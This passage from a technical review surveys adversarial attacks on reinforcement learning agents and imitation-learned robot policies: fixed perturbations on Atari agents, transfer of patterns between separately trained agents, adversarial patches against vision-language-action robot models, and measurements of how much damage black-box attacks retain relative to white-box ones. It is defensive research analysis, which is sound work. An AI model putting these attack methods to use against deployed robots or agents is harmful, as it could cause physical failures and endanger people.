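| OSFW, recomputed in each episode | −20.0 | 2.0 | None | 5.3 s per episode |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms |
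| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms |

On Freeway, the fixed patterns did 88% to 99% as much damage as FGSM. Plain averaging did slightly better than the more elaborate UAP-S and took a seventh of the time to prepare. The Pong results don't show which attack is strongest because nearly all of them drive the agent to the lowest possible score.

Plain averaging may work well because Atari frames are so similar. Tekgul and Marchal tested this by running OSFW(U) on an image classifier with varied photographs. It changed the classifier's prediction on at most 30% of images, compared with a published figure of 78% for the method behind UAP-S. Averaging would therefore probably be less effective against a robot that moves through varied surroundings.

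Tekgul and Marchal attacked the PPO controllers that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the simulated robots Walker2d and Humanoid. These controllers don't score individual actions, so the attacker looks for a pattern that lowers the critic's estimate of the state's value. FGSM did the most harm on Humanoid, but UAP-S did more than FGSM on Walker2d at ε ≥ 0.12. All the attacks needed budgets of about 0.2 to be effective. They attribute this to the objective, since an observation that looks worse to the critic doesn't necessarily make the actor choose a worse action. They suggest fitting the pattern to change the actor's output instead, but did not test this. Training an agent to resist perturbations helps protect it, though on Pong the protection failed once ε reached 0.02.

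Fixed patterns have had mixed results against newer agents. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested one on DreamerV3, a world-model agent, at ε = 24/255, about nine times the budget in the table above. They used the victim's weights to fit the pattern, with repeated gradient steps instead of DeepFool. It cut the average return from 952 to 731 on a walking task and from 10.1 to 7.1 on the survival game Crafter, but only from 21 to 18 on Pong. On the walking task, it did more harm than four existing attacks that compute a new perturbation for every frame. On Pong, one of those attacks lowered the return to 7, and the researchers' own attack lowered it to 3.

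The result is far from the DQN agent's −21, but the two experiments were set up differently. Wang and colleagues began attacking at step 200 and stopped each episode after 1,000 steps, so the victim kept any points it had already won and had less time to lose others. The victim's internal memory may also have helped. Wang and colleagues ran only five episodes per attack, and all six average returns under attack on Pong are whole numbers, which is unlikely for averages of five games unless the games were nearly identical. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much world models resist fixed patterns in general.

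### What the timings show

In Tekgul and Marchal's experiments, adding a stored pattern took about 0.027 ms, while FGSM took 1.3 ms on the Pong DQN agent and 2.1 ms on the PPO and A2C agents. Speed alone is a weak argument for the fixed pattern, though, because the victim's response time leaves the attacker about 16 ms per frame, enough for either attack. On the simulated robots, the limit was about 8 ms and FGSM took less than 0.4 ms.

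The stronger argument for fixed patterns is that they worked without changes to the stored frames, which FGSM had to rewrite to be effective. The speed of fixed patterns would matter more on slow hardware or for an attacker who has to target many agents at once.

The preparation times are short because the attacker already has the victim's weights. Without them, an attacker would first need a substitute for its gradient, and obtaining one could take far longer than the 138 seconds UAP-O needs.

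### Building the pattern from queries

Xiao and colleagues built a fixed pattern without the weights in 2019. The attack uses their central differences or adaptive sampling and works as follows:

1. Watch the first k frames of the episode.
2. Read the victim's Q-values on each of them and select the 20% of frames where these vary most between actions.
3. Estimate the gradient on each selected frame by querying the victim.
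4. Average the estimates, turn the average into a perturbation, and add it to every later frame.

They also tried using all k frames, or the 20% of them where the Q-values varied least. On TORCS, at ε = 0.05 and 0.1, using all k frames did nearly as much harm as the same attack with exact gradients computed from the weights. A random pattern, also fixed for the whole episode, was not effective, which shows that not just any constant disturbance works.

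A pattern computed from the frames with the most varied Q-values did more harm than one computed from the frames with the least varied. Xiao and colleagues prove that attacking a frame with more varied Q-values lowers the expected return more, assuming that more variance means a wider gap between good and bad actions. The proof is about which frames to attack, but their attack perturbs all the later frames and uses the variance only to choose where to measure the gradient. A better justification is that the average should favour the moments when a wrong move does a lot of harm, which is also the purpose of Tekgul and Marchal's filter.

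The number of frames required, k, depended on the game. On Pong, k = 10 was enough for a strong attack. On Enduro, a racing game, k = 160 worked better than 10 or 60. On TORCS, 10 frames were too few and 60 gave reasonably good results. Xiao and colleagues report that at least one value of k worked well in each of their other environments. An attacker who can't test on the victim wouldn't know which value to use.

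For k = 10, the attacker measures two frames, which takes 28,224 queries with central differences. For k = 160, the attacker measures 32 frames, which takes about 450,000. Ten iterations of adaptive sampling would reduce these totals to roughly 2,500 and 39,500, though Xiao and colleagues found that more iterations produced a stronger attack. All of these totals are small compared with the queries needed to estimate a new gradient on every frame of a long game.

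Xiao and colleagues class the attack as fast enough to run in real time, which is true only once the pattern exists. At one millisecond per query, measuring two frames would take 28 seconds, and the game would have to wait. Tekgul and Marchal make the same criticism of the version that uses the weights, which took 5.3 seconds on Pong. They calculate that the attacker would have to stop the game or let about 100 states pass before starting.

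An attacker with a second instance of the victim could avoid the delay by building the pattern beforehand. This should work across episodes, since OSFW(U) built its pattern from one recorded episode and the pattern ruined the agent's play in others. However, OSFW(U) used exact gradients, whereas Xiao and colleagues estimated their patterns and applied them to later frames of the same episode.

### One pattern for each action

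All of these patterns are meant to make the victim choose badly, but not in any specific way. CopyCAT (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) uses constant perturbations to control what the victim does. Tekgul and Marchal, who discuss it among the white-box attacks, say it uses a different universal perturbation for each action to make the victim follow a policy the attacker has chosen.

At each step, the attacker chooses an action for the victim to take and adds the pattern for that action to the observation. In a game with six actions, the attacker stores six patterns. Adding a pattern is as quick as before, but the attacker now has to read the observation and run their own policy to choose the action.

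When the attacker switches from the pattern for "up" to the one for "down", the frames already in the victim's stack still carry the old pattern. Unless the attacker can rewrite those frames, the victim receives a mixture of the two patterns for the next few decisions. This problem doesn't arise with a single pattern, and it should matter least in games where the attacker wants the same action for many frames.

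Korkmaz's linear argument, described earlier, may explain why one constant pattern can produce one chosen action in many states. Tekgul and Asokan (2023) provide some practical support in *FLARE*, a paper on protecting agents from theft. They fitted fixed patterns to an agent and report that these push it towards the same wrong action from different states, whereas the patterns UAP finds push it towards whichever wrong action is nearest in each state.

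### Moving a pattern between agents

The most practical black-box attack would be to fit one perturbation on a surrogate and apply it to the victim without any queries. Tekgul and Marchal left this to future work. The evidence on whether it would work comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

Korkmaz's cross-game directions, covered above, directly test whether a fixed perturbation transfers between separately trained agents. Directions found with the elastic-net search transferred, but those found with C&W often failed to.

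Tekgul and Asokan come closer to the case of two agents trained on the same game, but they wanted patterns that mislead an agent and any stolen copy of it without misleading an independently trained agent, so that an owner could prove theft. Their method therefore penalises patterns that transfer to independently trained agents. To check whether somebody could make a false accusation, they also fitted patterns without the penalty, which are ordinary universal perturbations.

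They trained six agents for each combination of game and algorithm, all with the same network design. They fitted patterns to one agent, the source, and added them to the observations of the others for 40 steps at a time. They measured action agreement, the share of those steps in which the other agent chose the same action as the source when both received the altered frame. The table gives the average agreement for the agent that played most like the source and for the remaining agents.

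| Game and algorithm | Most similar agent, ε = 0.05 | Most similar agent, ε = 0.2 | Other agents, ε = 0.05 | Other agents, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| MsPacman, A2C | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Patterns transferred much better between PPO agents on Pong than between the other agents in the table. For the DQN agents, agreement was close to zero for all but the most similar pair, even at 20 times the budget that had reduced the score of Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agent to −21.

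Agreement with the source agent doesn't establish whether the attack would succeed. Another agent may choose a different wrong action and lose just as much return, yet count as disagreeing. Two good agents may also choose the same action with or without a pattern. Tekgul and Asokan did not report how much return the other agents lost.

UAP looks for the smallest pattern that changes the action, so its pattern often leaves part of the budget unused and moves the victim only just across a decision boundary. Tekgul and Asokan compared it with their own method, which uses the full budget, on agents that they had trained for 200 more episodes. In states where the original and retrained DQN agents on Pong chose the same action without a pattern, they still agreed 92% of the time with the full-budget pattern added, but only 12% of the time with the UAP pattern. A pattern that depends so closely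 on one set of weights is unlikely to transfer well to an agent with entirely different weights. An attacker using a surrogate should probably average gradients and use the whole budget, even though the resulting pattern is easier to notice.

Neither study fitted a perturbation over a whole episode on one agent and then measured how much it reduced the return of another agent trained on the same game. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tests universal perturbations across separately trained policies, but for robots that learned by imitation. The experiment on reinforcement learning agents would take few resources with existing tools, and would need small perturbation budgets and a fixed random perturbation as a baseline.

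## Transfer between robot policies learned from demonstrations

Researchers have run the missing experiment on robots that learn by imitation. They fitted a perturbation on one policy and measured how much performance another policy lost. In behaviour cloning, the usual form of imitation learning, a person operates the robot and a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded observations. Training uses no reward, though some designers improve the policy afterwards with reinforcement learning.

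These policies are still relevant because the attacker faces much the same problem. The network acts on images in a loop, as a game-playing agent does, and one wrong movement can leave the robot in a position it can't recover from. The copies that eavesdroppers trained in the attacks described earlier were also behaviour cloning policies, but they imitated the victim instead of a person.

### One pattern against five imitation algorithms

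In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues compared five ways of learning from demonstrations:

- Vanilla behaviour cloning predicts the action directly and minimises the squared error.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of past observations and predicts a mixture of several likely actions.
- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) learns to score pairs of observation and action, then searches for the action with the best score.
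- Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of actions.
- VQ-BeT translates short sequences of actions into discrete codes and predicts the codes.

Each policy controlled a simulated robot arm from two 84×84 camera images. The arm had to lift a cube (Lift), move a drinks can into a bin (Can), or fit a square nut onto a rod (Square). Kalra and colleagues built the perturbation by projected gradient ascent on the policy's training loss, summing the gradients over the demonstration images before each step. The budget was ε = 0.0625, about six times the largest budget Tekgul and Marchal used on Atari.

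The pattern computed with the victim's weights left no policy with a success rate above 5% on Can or Square. Without the pattern, four of the five policies had succeeded in 50% to 97% of attempts on those tasks. IBC looks like an exception on Lift, where its success rate fell only from 76% to 69%, but it had barely learned Can and Square.

The transfer attack adds a pattern computed on one policy to the images given to another. The table omits IBC. Its last column uses the most harmful of the four patterns from other algorithms, which a real attacker couldn't identify without testing the patterns on the victim.

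| Task and victim | Random noise | Victim's own weights | Same algorithm, another training run | Most harmful other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, vanilla | 72% | 0% | 2% | 1% (Diffusion Policy) |
| Can, LSTM-GMM | 83% | 5% | 48% | 11% (Diffusion Policy) |
| Can, Diffusion Policy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 31% (vanilla) |
| Can, VQ-BeT | 93% | 1% | 30% | 50% (Diffusion Policy) |
| Square, vanilla | 64% | 0% | 7% | 4% (Diffusion Policy) |
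| Square, LSTM-GMM | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% (Diffusion Policy) |
| Square, Diffusion Policy | 96% | 1% | 12% | 87% (VQ-BeT) |
| Square, VQ-BeT | 68% | 2% | 10% | 22% (Diffusion Policy) |

Patterns made on Diffusion Policy transferred best, but on Square, patterns made on the other algorithms had little effect on Diffusion Policy. One possible reason is that Diffusion Policy had learned Square far better than the others (96% against at most 59%), so it may depend on image features that any competent policy needs. Kalra and colleagues didn't test this.

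On Lift, transfer mostly failed. Vanilla, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT victims still succeeded at least 93% of the time against patterns from other algorithms. Diffusion Policy's success rate was 97% against a pattern made on another of its training runs, but 47% against one made with its own weights. The 88% reduction the paper reports on Lift comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%. Random noise alone cut that rate to 41%, so nearly two-thirds of the drop can be produced without a surrogate.

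Each transfer test stays within one task. All five algorithms use the same design of image encoder (the part of the network that turns pixels into features), a ResNet-18 trained together with the rest of the policy. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the encoder, but doesn't test transfer between different encoder designs or tasks.

### Patches against vision-language-action models

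A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a larger kind of imitation policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. An image encoder converts the images into feature vectors, a language model combines these with the instruction, and the last part of the network produces an action. Developers usually build a VLA by fine-tuning a public vision-language model on robot demonstrations.

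Most transfer attacks on VLAs use a patch, a small square that replaces part of the image. It typically measures 50×50 pixels in a 224×224 image, about 5% of the area. It is a universal perturbation, but ε doesn't limit it, so its pixels can take any value. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, reduced success on simulated tasks by up to 100% with patches designed to distort the output actions. They computed the patches with the victim's weights.

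Two later studies measured transfer on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built their patch using a version of OpenVLA, a public VLA, that its developers had fine-tuned on the Long suite. The patch pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values, draws the language model's attention towards itself, and makes its own features mismatch the instruction. They then attacked OpenVLA-OFT, which uses an improved fine-tuning recipe, and π0, which has a different backbone, training data and way of generating actions.

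*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started from the OpenVLA version for the Spatial suite. The researchers observed that a VLA has to locate the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patch weakens the features of the real arm and makes its own features resemble those of an arm. They also attacked other OpenVLA versions, UniVLA, which learns a shared code for actions partly from videos without action labels, and CronusVLA, which reads several frames at once.

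| Surrogate | Victim | No patch | Random patch | Patch from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (Long) | OpenVLA, with its weights | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA (Long) | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | – | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA (Long) | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | – | 43.5% |
| OpenVLA (Long) | π0 | 92.0% | – | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA (Spatial) | Itself | 84.0% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
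| OpenVLA (Spatial) | OpenVLA for the other three suites | 71.3% | 66.5% | 0.1% |
| OpenVLA (Spatial) | UniVLA, four versions | 95.0% | 93.2% | 26.5% |
| OpenVLA (Spatial) | CronusVLA, four versions | 91.8% | 90.5% | 79.0% |

The figures are average success rates, and those from Fu and colleagues were converted from failure rates. Transfer is almost perfect between versions of the same model and weak between some of the less similar models. The difference is larger for the older action-based patches. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the strongest of these patches made the other OpenVLA versions fail 96% of the time, but UniVLA only 18% and CronusVLA 13%. The patches depend on how OpenVLA encodes actions, and the other models encode them differently.

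Both studies also computed patches from BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 real robot recordings, and tested them in simulation. The patch by Lu and colleagues was much less effective when computed from this data, leaving the OpenVLA-OFT model for all suites with a 40% success rate instead of 6%. The patch by Fu and colleagues worked as well as before, perhaps because a robot arm is recognisable in both real recordings and simulation.

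The evidence from real robots is thin. Lu and colleagues tried their patch on a physical robot in three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. They compared these runs with normal ones but report no trials with a random patch, so the mere presence of a patch might explain some of the failures. Fu and colleagues scored their attack only in simulation.

### What a public encoder gives the attacker

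If a victim policy uses a public image encoder unchanged, an attacker can download the same encoder and compute exactly how any patch will change the victim's features. This gives the attacker white-box access to the encoder but not to the rest of the policy. The attacker needs no queries, recordings or simulator, but must know or guess which encoder the victim uses.

Fine-tuning weakens this access by changing the encoder. Lu and colleagues model the change by assuming that the victim's features are a linear function of the surrogate's, plus a remainder:

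f′(x) = f(x)·A + e(x),

where f and f′ are the two encoders and A is a fixed matrix. Suppose a patch moves the surrogate's features by Δ and changes the remainder by at most r. Subtracting the clean features from the patched ones shows that the victim's features move by at least

σ·‖Δ‖ − r,

where σ is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector. If ‖Δ‖ is 10, σ is 0.3 and r is 1, the victim's features move by at least 2. With σ = 0.05 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

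The second case may well be the realistic one, since a matrix with thousands of rows can easily have a direction that it shrinks almost to zero. The linear map that Lu and colleagues fitted between the two sets of features explained only about 65% of the variation. Even a guaranteed shift in the features might not change the action. Their ablation is better evidence. The OpenVLA-OFT models for separate suites had a success rate of 61.5% when attacked with a patch from real recordings. That rate rose to 85.8% when Lu and colleagues removed the part of the objective that moves the encoder's features, but by no more than two points when they removed either the attention part or the instruction part.

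*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who has the victim's image and text encoders but not its language model or action output. Averaged over the four suites, the attacker's patches cut OpenVLA's success rate from 75% to 0%, OpenVLA-OFT's from 97% to 35% and π0's from 85% to 54%. Random patches reduced the three models' success rates to 53%, 86% and 81%. π0 is vulnerable to an attacker who has its encoders, although the patch that Lu and colleagues made on OpenVLA barely affected π0. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

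An attacker might have only the model from which developers built the victim. Fu and colleagues came close to this case when they computed their patch from real recordings on the general OpenVLA-7B model. With this patch, the four versions fine-tuned for LIBERO failed at least 99% of the time. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an earlier ancestor, the public vision-language model before any robot training. This is Prismatic-7B for OpenVLA and UniVLA, and PaliGemma-3B for π0.5, a later model in π0's family. They report substantial drops in success, largest on tasks that require the robot to find a precise location from the instruction. The attack had almost no effect on policies whose fine-tuning had rewritten the inherited features, or on those that refine their actions over many steps.

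Differences in patch placement complicate these comparisons. Pang and colleagues put the patch at a random position, where a patch of pure noise cut OpenVLA's success rate from 69% to 49% and UniVLA's from 93% to 68%. A plain grey square harmed OpenVLA about as much, probably because any randomly placed square sometimes hides the object the robot needs. Lu and colleagues chose positions that kept objects visible. A 20-point drop could therefore be evidence of transfer in their study but not in Pang and colleagues' study.

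Attacks are more likely to transfer between policies descended from the same model, but they don't always. Shared ancestry is consistent with the strong transfer between OpenVLA and UniVLA, but under the patch from Fu and colleagues, the UniVLA version for the Goal suite failed only 25% of the time, while the other three versions failed 81% to 100% of the time. The two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT also descend from the same model, yet one still succeeded 6% of the time and the other 44%.

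Researchers disagree about which weakness lets patches transfer. Fu and colleagues think it is the policies' reliance on seeing the arm, and their patches do look like metal joints and grippers. Xu and colleagues suggest that encoders overfit to arms because an arm appears in nearly every training image. Lu and colleagues consider arm-like patterns a sign of overfitting to the surrogate, and say their own patch, which doesn't resemble an arm, is more general. Wang, Li and Xu (2026) partly reconcile these views in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They measured how closely the features at each image position match those of a real robot. The patch by Lu and colleagues also produced robot-like features where it sits, so a patch that looks abstract to people can still have arm-like features in the encoder.

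Wang, Li and Xu also computed seven kinds of patch on the Spatial suite alone and tested them on all four suites. OpenVLA's success rate never exceeded 10%. Patches therefore transfer easily between tasks when the victim policies derive from the same model and control the same robot.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The behaviour cloning results make it more plausible that one fixed pattern fitted on a surrogate could make a separately trained reinforcement learning agent fail. They measure whether the victim completed its task, which the earlier tests of action agreement did not. Much as Huang and colleagues saw on Atari, a surrogate trained with the victim's own algorithm often, though not always, worked best.

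Transfer rates would probably be lower than those in the first table if the victim had learned by trial and error. The main reason to doubt transfer between reinforcement learning agents is that they learn from different data. This mostly doesn't apply to policies cloned for the same task, which usually learn from the same or very similar recordings.

The argument about shared encoders applies only to agents that start from a public encoder. The Atari agents in earlier sections learned their features from the game's own pixels, and the controllers for Walker2d and Hopper read joint sensors, so they have no image encoder to inherit. The weakness is most likely to persist in VLAs that developers train further with reinforcement learning, but these studies don't describe any of their victims as such a model. An easy test would be to apply an existing patch to the same model before and after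 the reinforcement learning stage. The result would probably depend on how much that stage changes the encoder, given what Pang and colleagues found about fine-tuning.

Kalra and colleagues point out that methods based on estimated value don't apply to a policy trained without rewards. This rules out attacks like the reward eavesdropper's, which relies on a value estimator. Success rates don't capture partial damage. A robot that knocks over two cups before placing the third correctly can count as a success, while a reward function might penalise it heavily.

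Patches can't be compared with perturbations limited by ε, because they can change a few pixels by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. They suit agents with cameras, since an attacker could print a patch and leave it in view without touching the robot's software, which wouldn't be possible in Pong.

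## Comparisons of the same attack with and without the weights

One number can express how much an attacker loses by not having the weights. Let R₀ be the victim's return without an attack, R_w its return under an attack computed with its weights, and R_b its return under the same attack computed without them. The share of white-box damage is

share = (R₀ − R_b) / (R₀ − R_w).

For a safety cost, which rises under attack, the share is (C_b − C₀) / (C_w − C₀). A share of 0% means the black-box attack did no harm, and 100% means it did as much harm as the attack with the weights.

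Both differences start from the unattacked level because dividing the raw scores is misleading. In a trial on a real robot, described below, the victim's cost was 9.0% without an attack, 8.0% under random noise and 83.9% under a white-box attack. Dividing 8.0 by 83.9 would make the noise appear a tenth as damaging as the white-box attack, although it did no harm.

The share measures the value of the weights only if the two tests differ solely in which network supplies the gradient. The victim must be the same trained network in both tests, because agents that differ only in their random seed can differ in how easily they are misled. Both attacks also need the same budget, objective, and number and size of gradient steps.

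The number of steps is the hardest of these to settle. Extra steps usually help an attacker who has the weights, but without them they may only fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, as Inkawhich and colleagues suspected. Using the same number with and without the weights is the right way to measure the quality of the surrogate's gradient. A real attacker would prefer the number that works best without the weights, but would have to guess it.

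### A mobile robot on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues made this comparison on a physical robot, a ROSMASTER R2, which drove 300-step segments of an indoor track from a fixed start. The victim was a PPO policy trained on the robot itself, with a penalty for speeding. An encoder compressed each camera image to 128 numbers. The policy took these numbers, along with the measured speed and turning rate, and chose the throttle and steering.

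The attack changed each of these 130 numbers by up to ε = 0.1. It therefore assumes an attacker with access to the robot's perception software, and Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera. As in their simulations, the black-box attacker built its models from recorded driving.

A step counted as a violation if the robot exceeded 0.36 metres per second or turned faster than 0.85 radians per second. If the robot left the track, the segment ended and its remaining steps counted as violations. The cost is the percentage of the 300 steps that counted as violations. A robot that had no violations before leaving the track after 93 steps would have a cost of 207/300, or 69%.

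| Attack | Source of the gradient | Segments | Left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 0 | 9.0% |
| Uniform noise | – | 5 | 0 | 8.0% |
| Action discrepancy | Victim's weights | 5 | 5 | 83.9% |
| Action discrepancy | Surrogate | 10 | 4 | 34.7% |
| Fan and colleagues' own | Victim's weights | 5 | 5 | 81.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' own | Surrogate | 19 | 17 | 65.2% |

The action-discrepancy attack pushes the action as far as possible from the one the policy would have chosen. Its share is (34.7 − 9.0) / (83.9 − 9.0), or about 34%. Fan and colleagues' own attack steers the agent towards states that look forbidden, and its share is (65.2 − 9.0) / (81.9 − 9.0), or about 77%.

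Without the weights, the action-discrepancy attack was 49.2 percentage points less effective (p = 0.005) and the paper's own attack was 16.8 points less effective (p = 0.24). Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if access to the weights made no difference. The trial is good evidence that the action-discrepancy attack is weaker without the weights, but it doesn't establish whether the paper's own attack is, because a gap of 16.8 points could easily arise by chance with so few segments.

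The white-box results come from only five segments per attack. Five exits in five segments are consistent with a true exit rate as low as about 50%, and 17 exits in 19 segments with a rate between about 67% and 99%, so the shares of 34% and 77% are rough estimates. The difference between the two attacks without the weights is better supported (p = 0.007). Another action-based attack, also computed on the surrogate, had a mean cost of 30.8% over 15 segments, again well below the paper's own attack (p = 0.004).

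Fan and colleagues pooled four sessions over two days and did not alternate the attacks within a session, so changes in the robot or the room could have affected the averages. Their attack had the higher mean cost in all four comparisons they could make within a single session, which makes such changes a less likely explanation for its advantage.

With the weights, the paper's own attack and the action-discrepancy attack did almost equal harm. Without them, the paper's attack did nearly twice as much harm as the other, possibly because a large enough change to the steering takes a robot off the track whatever its direction, while a smaller change has to be in the right direction. The paper's attack gets that direction from models of the task, which do not depend on the victim. The number of steps may also have contributed. The action-discrepancy attack took 100 steps in the simulations and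 the paper's attack took 25, so if the robot trial kept those settings, the action-discrepancy attack had more opportunity to overfit the surrogate.

### The same attack on simulated agents

In Fan and colleagues' simulations of three of the robot tasks described earlier, the attack computed through the surrogate did 96% of the white-box attack's damage on CarCircle, 63% on DroneCircle and 25% on DroneRun, all at ε = 0.10. The white-box averages come from 20 episodes per task and the black-box averages from 50. The objective and the budget were the same throughout, so the share can vary almost fourfold with the task alone.

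The choice of attack matters as much on Atari. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests nine attacks on the same agents, both with the victim's weights and through substitute policies. It limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to 1.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the four stacked frames, changes each value by about 0.009. The table gives the average returns of the DQN agents, which scored 355.8 on Breakout and 19.8 on Pong without an attack.

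| Attack | Breakout, with weights | Breakout, substitute | Share | Pong, with weights | Pong, substitute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.3 | 118.3 | 74% | −20.3 | 18.4 | 4% |
| Skip | 31.5 | 88.5 | 82% | −18.4 | 18.1 | 5% |
| S-T | 57.7 | 68.3 | 96% | −17.9 | 18.1 | 5% |
| EDGE | 43.3 | 56.9 | 96% | −19.4 | −9.2 | 74% |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 98.5 | 83% | −21.0 | −10.3 | 74% |
| advRL-GAN | 32.4 | 40.6 | 97% | −12.4 | −13.6 | 103% |
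| TSGE | 6.4 | 43.7 | 89% | −15.3 | −11.5 | 89% |
| PIA | 35.2 | 53.5 | 94% | −17.2 | −9.9 | 80% |
| AAT | 6.6 | 28.3 | 94% | −21.0 | −18.3 | 94% |

Skip is Kos and Song's attack on selected frames, S-T is Lin and colleagues' timed attack, and EDGE combines a method for finding critical frames with the C&W search. The other five learn how to perturb the victim over a whole game. PA-AD, for example, trains one component to choose how the victim's decisions should shift and uses another to compute a perturbation that causes that shift. AAT, the paper's own method, uses a transformer network to generate each perturbation from the preceding states and perturbations.

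Without the weights, FGSM kept 74% of its damage on Breakout and 4% on Pong. Against the A3C, TRPO and PPO agents on Pong, it kept only about 2%. Skip and S-T did equally badly there, while EDGE and the five learned attacks kept at least 74%. A plausible partial explanation is that an attack that plans over a whole game learns which disturbances reliably lose points, and these carry over to other agents better than the gradient at a single frame does. The explanation is only partial because EDGE does not learn in this way and still transferred.

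The difference between the games may be due to the substitutes rather than the games. The Pong substitute was an A2C agent with a different network design from the victims, and other games used different substitutes. A single substitute whose gradients happened to align badly with all four victims would produce the same pattern. Training several substitutes per game would help separate the effect of the game from that of the substitute.

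The white-box and black-box versions of a learned attack also differ more than those of FGSM, because they are separately trained attackers and one may have trained better. AAT, for example, learned from 40,000 recorded games, played by the victim in the white-box test and by substitutes in the black-box test. Differences in training might explain why PA-AD did more harm to the TRPO and PPO agents on Pong through a substitute than with their weights, with shares of 113% and 118%.

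### Two comparisons published only as plots

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of running FGSM without the agent's weights. On the driving simulator TORCS, attacks using finite differences and attacks through the copy described earlier both did more harm than attacks through a separately trained surrogate.

This order matches how much each attacker learns from the victim. Finite differences estimate the victim's gradient, so the attack is the same as the white-box attack except for measurement error. A copy is trained on the victim's scores, while a separately trained surrogate shares only the task with the victim. Huang and colleagues' 2017 Atari results are consistent with this order.

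The TORCS ranking comes from only one task at two large perturbation budgets, about 13 and 25 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Inkawhich and colleagues found no such advantage for copies on Atari.

Andam and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison on teams of agents. Their white-box attack and their attack through a copy both lower the probability of each agent's preferred action, using ten steps of ε/10. The attacks differ only in which policy supplies the gradient. They tested 22 tasks over a range of budgets, with 50 episodes per result, but published the returns as curves, so exact shares can't be read from them.

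They also tested an attacker who reads the agents' observations but never their actions. This attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then looks for perturbations that make the predictions fail. The idea is that agents who perceive different situations can't coordinate. On two of the six StarCraft combat tasks, this attack was almost as effective as the white-box attack. That may partly reflect a weakness in the white-box attack, which tries to change individual actions regardless of whether the team still wins.

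### The measured gaps

The table lists comparisons in which the same victims faced both attacks that used their weights and attacks that did not. All the studies except Xiao and colleagues' are from 2025 or 2026. The shares are calculated from the published averages.

| Study | Victims | Attacks compared | Random-noise baseline | Share of white-box damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Mobile robot | Action discrepancy, surrogate or victim | Yes | 34% |
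| Fan and colleagues | Mobile robot | Their own, surrogate or victim | Yes | 77% |
| Fan and colleagues | Three simulated robots | Their own, surrogate or victim | Yes | 25%, 63% and 96% |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* | Four agents on Breakout | FGSM, substitute or victim | No | 74% to 77% |
| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* | Four agents on Pong | FGSM, substitute or victim | No | 2% to 4% |
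| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* | DQN agents on both games | Eight other attacks | No | 5% to 103% |
| Kalra and colleagues | Robot arms trained by imitation, two tasks | One fixed pattern, from another training run or the victim | Yes | 45% to 100%, counted from the noise level |
| Huang, Jin and colleagues | Rainbow agents on three Atari games | SEBA without the weights, PA-AD with them | No | 43% to 94% |
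| Andam and colleagues | Teams on 22 tasks | Same objective, copy or victim | Most harmful of five kinds | Plots only |
| Xiao and colleagues | Driving agent | FGSM, with four sources of gradient | For fixed patterns only | Plots only |

Huang, Jin and colleagues compare two different attacks, so their results show how close a particular black-box method came to a strong white-box one, but not how much access to the weights affects either attack.

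### What distorts the gap

A large perturbation budget can completely hide the gap between white-box and black-box attacks. On Huang, Jin and colleagues' Hopper Stand task, white-box PGD and the query-based SimBA both cut the return almost to zero. SimBA therefore did over 99% as much damage as PGD, but neither attack could have reduced the return much further. On the mobile robot, doubling ε to 0.2 increased the damage from Fan and colleagues' white-box attack only from 81.9% to 88.4%. A black-box attack at that budget could therefore close the gap partly because the white-box attack had little more damage left to do.

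A weak white-box attack makes the share too large. In Pong experiments by Huang, Jin and colleagues, their SEBA attack cut the agent's return from 21 to 3 without the weights. The white-box attack that followed the victim's value estimate left the return at 14, the one that maximised the change in the victim's action probabilities left it at 15, and PA-AD left it at −21. SEBA's reduction in return is 257%, 300% and 43% of the reductions from these three attacks, respectively.

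The first two white-box attacks target only the current decision, whereas PA-AD learns to lower the return over the whole game. Xiao and colleagues found a similar difference on TORCS, where a network trained with the victim's weights to lower the victim's total reward did more harm than FGSM. Measuring black-box attacks against FGSM there would make them all look closer to the white-box limit than they were.

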